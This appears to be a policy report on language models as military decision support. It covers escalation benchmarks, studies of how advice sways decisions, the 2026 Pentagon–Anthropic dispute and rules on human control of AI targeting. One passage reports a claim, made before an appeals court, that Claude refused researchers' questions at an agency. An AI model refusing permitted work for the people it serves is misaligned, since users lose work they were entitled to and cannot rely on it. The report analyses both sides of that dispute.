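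No study has changed the reward, the deadline, the role and the options one at a time while keeping the model and the text the same. The GPT-5.2 comparison suggests that the aim and consequences written into the prompt affect the results most, but it can't show how much each contributes.

### What a staff officer would ask for

Elbaum and Panter give a realistic example of how a command might use a language model. An officer at US European Command enters recent data on Russian troop movements and asks the model for ways to deter an attack. The officer doesn't ask the model to lead a country or tell it that only winning counts.

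Of the large tests, the nuclear benchmark comes closest, because the model must make a recommendation to a named state, and real planners also give leaders a set of options to compare. Its main weakness is that the researchers wrote the options, whereas the officer wants the model to think of them. The fixed choices leave out consulting allies, sending a private message and asking for more information, which are often the most useful steps early in a crisis. There are also no expert answers to the same scenarios, so we don't know whether a human adviser would threaten nuclear force less often.

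The small rerun with a "None of the above" option was closer to the officer's request. In the escalation scenarios, models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 answers and wrote their own proposal. Across all four subjects, they wrote 40 proposals, most of which combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one included a nuclear element.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a wargame in which an AI "National Security Council" produced long lists of recommendations on almost every aspect of the crisis, including evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communications. The human council concentrated on the few issues it considered most urgent. A long list can remind officials of something they forgot, but someone still has to set priorities,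 and reading the list takes time that a crisis may not allow. This was a single exercise, so it doesn't show how often a model would behave this way.

### Does the advice change what people decide?

All these tests measure what models recommend. There is little evidence on whether a recommendation changes an official's decision.

The most direct evidence comes from *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a study of 62 American military cadets. The cadets worked for three months with an adviser, either a humanoid robot or a person. They then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. After an initial choice, each cadet received written advice to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot's advice changed the answers of 20 out of 41 cadets, about the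 same proportion as the person's advice (10 out of 21).

The cadets then received the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original answer. Their final answers therefore depended heavily on which advice came last. However, the study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts. The dilemma also had no opponent who could respond, which makes it very different from an international crisis.

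Experiments with actual crisis scenarios have mostly tested whether AI was present rather than what it advised. The VCU Wilder School summarises two large simulations by Christopher Whyte with military and policy professionals. When AI served as an aid, participants behaved much as in an ordinary crisis. When it had authority to decide, they hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. The summary gives no effect sizes. In separate crisis simulations, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that the level of AI capability had no observable effect on players' strategy.

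Neither result shows what an official would do with a specific recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike. The European Leadership Network has called for experimental wargames on how AI influences "real people making hard decisions". Such an experiment could give many teams of officials the same crisis file, have each team record a decision, and then randomly assign each team a model's recommendation, a human adviser's recommendation or none. If some recommendations were deliberately reckless, researchers could also measure how often officials noticed.

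## Rules on human control and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments have already decided what language models may do for their armed forces, without waiting for better experiments. In the United States, this led to a public dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than decision support. Few rules deal specifically with decision support.

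### From contract terms to court

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy in a memo of 9 January 2026 headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Defense One (2026) quotes an instruction in the memo to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by early July. Under such a clause, a supplier can't forbid a use that the law allows.

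Anthropic's contracts excluded two uses, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He refused to allow mass surveillance of people in the United States, arguing that the law had not caught up with what AI can infer from data that the government can buy without a warrant. He also refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He considered current models too unreliable for such weapons, but thought the weapons might one day prove critical for defence.

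These two limits allowed AI-supported targeting as long as a person made the decision. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital, and listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude. A model could therefore help find a target, rank it and recommend a weapon. The limits also set no minimum time for a person to review a recommendation before approving it.

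The two sides already distrusted each other because of a US raid in which the military had reportedly used Claude. According to Fortune (2026), a Palantir executive took an inquiry from Anthropic as disapproval and told the Pentagon about it. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon or raising concerns about them with its partners.

The Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic, to designate it a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon treated Claude as a danger in the second threat and as essential in the third. O'Brien (2026) reported that the company had until Friday 27 February to give in. It refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products,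 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI.

The bombing of Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System. Anthropic received the formal letter of designation on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to challenge the designation in court, but also to keep supplying the models at nominal cost so that troops would not lose tools "in the middle of major combat operations". The Pentagon's deadline for ending all its Anthropic-related activities was 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

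The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. It won the first in California on 27 August. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic by telling contractors to cut unrelated business with it.

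On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in this case covers interference by "any person", whereas the one in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", so the majority did not require the Pentagon to show hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

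On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to accept, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its contracts.

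### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon has a strong argument about reliability. A commander who builds an operation around a model needs to know that it won't refuse to work halfway through, and lives may depend on that. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the appeals court: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The government, unlike a supplier, also answers to voters and Congress for how it fights.

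Anthropic has since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The evidence about the operation is harder to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to any particular operation. The published summaries do not identify the operation, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was applying one of its two exceptions or interfering more widely.

Anthropic's best argument is that the maker of a product knows where it fails and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and may choose a supplier that suits it better. On this view, a refusal deprives the Pentagon of one product but leaves it free to fight as it likes. The argument is weaker if the product is hard to replace during a war, as Claude apparently was in March.

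The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, claimed on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also bar "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the terms restricted decision support itself. But Amodei mentioned only two exceptions, and the military had used Claude for operational planning. Michael may have meant the company's general terms for customers rather than its Pentagon contracts, which are not public.

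Contract terms would be a weak public safeguard even if Anthropic had won everything it asked for. They are private, a company can change them, and a rival can take the company's place, as OpenAI and xAI did. "Any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and for software that advises on targets, that protection depends on a handful of rules.

### Which rules reach software that only advises

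| Rule | Does it bind? | Does it cover a system that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, all parties to a war | Yes, through the attack that follows the advice |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The US military, as internal policy | Only if the software is part of a weapon system |
| US joint targeting doctrine (April 2026) | The US military, though commanders may depart from it in exceptional cases | Yes |
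| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | States have not agreed on an instrument | Mostly no |
| US-Chinese statement (2024) | No | It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the advice |

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapons whose own software finds possible targets and alerts an operator to them, but appears not to cover a separate planning platform such as Maven. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum time or standard of evidence for human judgment.

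The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. On 5 June, Trump ordered an update, according to Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish copy of a Bloomberg report, gives a 90-day deadline, which would have fallen in early September. Officials were still working on the revision that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report. Congress may also set rules. A Senate panel approved some in July, according to the title of Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law.

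The US targeting doctrine matters more to staff who use Maven. The Pentagon approved a version in April but did not publish it, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". To stop an attack, a person monitoring such a system has to notice a problem and intervene, while a person responsible for initiating the attack can do nothing. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

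The broadest of these texts is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it promise to test their systems, keep auditable documentation and train users to recognise automation bias, but no outside body checks whether they do. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises such initiatives for going no further than "responsibility", which can obscure duties states already have under international law.

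#### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) contrasts autonomous weapons with a remotely operated drone, where a person may make every decision about targets and force. Such a drone is outside the talks because a person makes those decisions, and a headquarters that uses AI to choose the drone's target would be outside them for the same reason.

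A draft text in September required a person to verify military targets identified by AI before an attack. According to Adevărul, the American and Russian delegations pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day, and negotiators removed this requirement along with others on predictability and ethics. The text was about autonomous weapons, so the requirement might not have applied to decision-support systems such as Maven or Lavender. But it would have given states agreed language on checking a machine's output, which they could have used elsewhere.

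In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. In November, a review conference gave government experts two more years to develop one and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

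#### The nuclear pledge

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement did not define control or include any means of verification. A leader could honour it while relying on a single AI system for the warning, the assessment of the enemy's intentions and the list of options.

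The United States had made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. An early version of the Political Declaration used similar wording, but the final version left it out. The word "informing" matters because errors such as the 1983 false alarm arise at that stage. Even the broader wording doesn't require the human to have a second, independent source of information.

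### When a commander approves a recommendation

The law of armed conflict contains no exception for decisions based on a machine's advice, so the duties of precaution and proportionality apply to them in full. The United States has not joined the 1977 treaty that spells out these duties, but it accepts the basic duties.

Suppose a system recommends bombing a two-storey building, which it classifies as a command post with 0.9 confidence. It estimates that three civilians will die, and the commander has ten minutes to decide.

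| What the commander must judge | What staff can check in ten minutes | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the building is a military target | The date of the last image, the no-strike list, and whether the supporting reports have separate sources | Watching the building for a day |
| How many civilians the strike would harm | When and how the software counted the people inside | Making a new count |
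| What the strike would achieve | Whether recent reports still place the unit there | Whether its loss would affect the battle |
| Whether another method would do less harm | A smaller bomb or a later hour | Moving another aircraft into range |

If these checks raise a doubt that only watching the post for a day could resolve, the commander's duty depends on why there are only ten minutes to decide. If the post is directing rockets at a town, people could die during the wait, and the commander may have to decide on incomplete evidence. Waiting is feasible if the post will still be there tomorrow and the only reason for the deadline is that headquarters wants a certain number of strikes by midnight.

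Human Rights Watch argues more generally that a force that chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for checks can't use the lack of time as an excuse. Military lawyers can reply that which checks are feasible depends partly on military considerations, including the value of surprise. That reply is weaker when the target is a fixed building that staff could have checked before the war, as at Minab.

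Proportionality assessments can also go wrong when the estimates of military advantage and civilian harm come from the same database. If a former barracks is now a clinic, an outdated record would lead the software to overstate the military advantage and count no patients. Both errors would make a strike look proportionate. Someone must therefore verify what the building is before anyone weighs the harm.

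#### Who answers for an error

Courts judge commanders by what they could reasonably have known when they attacked. In its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia assessed proportionality from the standpoint of a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the available information. That information includes a score of 0.9 on a screen, but also a recent photograph that staff could have opened in a minute, or a notice that the software performs badly in cities.

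A commander who made those checks and was honestly mistaken would usually not be guilty of a war crime, which generally requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness. The case is less clear if the commander knew that one recommendation in ten was wrong and approved them all without reading them. Superiors can also be responsible for crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. A superior who sets a quota that leaves no time for checking may therefore bear more blame than the officer who approves the recommendations.

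The state remains responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces, even if no individual committed a crime. It can't transfer that responsibility to a supplier by contract. But victims can rarely sue a foreign military successfully, and they may not learn that software was involved. Human Rights Watch adds that licensing arrangements and the many companies involved make it harder to trace a violation. Blanchard and Bruun see over-reliance as the distinctive legal risk of decision support, because the human can become a passive approver and still be the person who formally made the legal judgement.

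States must also review new weapons and methods of warfare for legality before using them. It is less clear whether they must review planning software, which is not a weapon but can change how a force selects all its targets. A state could still review such software voluntarily.

### The proposed remedies

Blanchard and Bruun, writing for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, compare three diplomatic options: adding decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process, or taking no specific approach. They think the evidence could justify any of the three and recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. Armed forces could object that decision support is too broad a category, covering everything from supply planning to target lists, and that negotiating about it would expose secret methods. A process limited to targeting would avoid most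 of the first problem. States could agree on duties, such as keeping records, without revealing how their software works.

States could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, where diplomats have experience with questions of human control. But those talks have gone on for more than a decade without agreement on a treaty, so a separate process seems better, though it might be just as slow. States have begun to discuss decision support in informal UN exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026.

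For those exchanges, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states had rules to ensure reliable data, meaningful human control and traceable outputs. The organisation argues that armed forces are now testing these systems on the battlefield, where an error can kill someone.

The military objection to a moratorium is that adversaries would ignore it and nobody could verify it. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same computer can run a target-ranking program or a supply schedule. A ban might also remove tools that protect civilians, such as the function Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike to look for evidence that would disqualify a target. Supporters can reply that the law of armed conflict doesn't allow a state to take fewer precautions because its enemy does. They could also exempt software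 that only raises doubts about a target, since it would not be used to justify an attack. That narrower ban would be easier to defend, but the September negotiations suggest that the United States and Russia would oppose it too.

#### Limits on speed and volume

Human Rights Watch also wants the speed and scale of military AI to stay within users' "cognitive capacities". A force could do this by setting a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets per reviewer.

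Commanders value speed highly. In a 2025 trial in Estonia, the British military presented its ASGARD targeting system as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes Hegseth's complaint that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The revised US doctrine suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. On this view, a fixed limit on autonomy would give the initiative to an enemy that has no such limit.

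A limit that depends on the number of reviewers would meet part of this objection. If two people had to examine each target separately for 20 minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 667 hours of work. To finish in a day, the force would need 28 reviewers on duty around the clock, or 84 people in total if each worked an eight-hour shift. It could still attack 1,000 targets a day, but only with enough reviewers. Defence against incoming missiles would need an exemption because it does not leave 20 minutes for review. An officer can also let 20 minutes pass without reading the file, so a minimum review time needs some test of whether the review works.

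#### Independent testing

Testers outside the command and the company could measure how often a system errs in particular terrain and weather, and how often reviewers catch its errors. Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common good practices for such tests. Armed forces can object that tests are slow, that software changes every few weeks, and that an enemy will behave differently in the next war than in the test data. Human Rights Watch accepts that tests give only a partial picture.

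Testers could run a new version alongside the old one, without letting staff act on the new version's output, and compare both with what investigators later learn. This would not delay current operations. It works best for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a building was a school, and is much less useful for testing predictions of an enemy's intentions. Testers with security clearance could keep the detailed results secret and publish only broad error rates, although even these might help an opponent choose where to hide.

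#### Records of overrides

A useful record would show what the system recommended, which evidence the reviewer opened, how long the review took, what the reviewer decided and why. Investigators could then reconstruct a mistake without relying on memory, as they did with the Aegis tapes after the Vincennes incident.

Commanders may worry that the records will expose officers to prosecution or, if stolen, reveal their methods to an enemy. The records could also discourage officers from overriding the software, because rejecting a sound recommendation would leave evidence of their caution, while they could blame the software if they approved a bad one. Superiors would have to treat reasonable overrides as part of the job and restrict access to the records.

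Like Maven's rejection rate, the number of overrides alone is weak evidence of how well review works. A headquarters could learn more by mixing files with known errors into the reviewers' work. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the review would be stopping about 70 per cent of errors of that kind. If they caught only five, it would be failing, however many hours of review the records showed. But a planted file could get through, and someone could attack the place it describes. The software would therefore have to remove every planted file before the approval stage, or the headquarters would have to run the test only in exercises, where reviewers may be more careful than in war.
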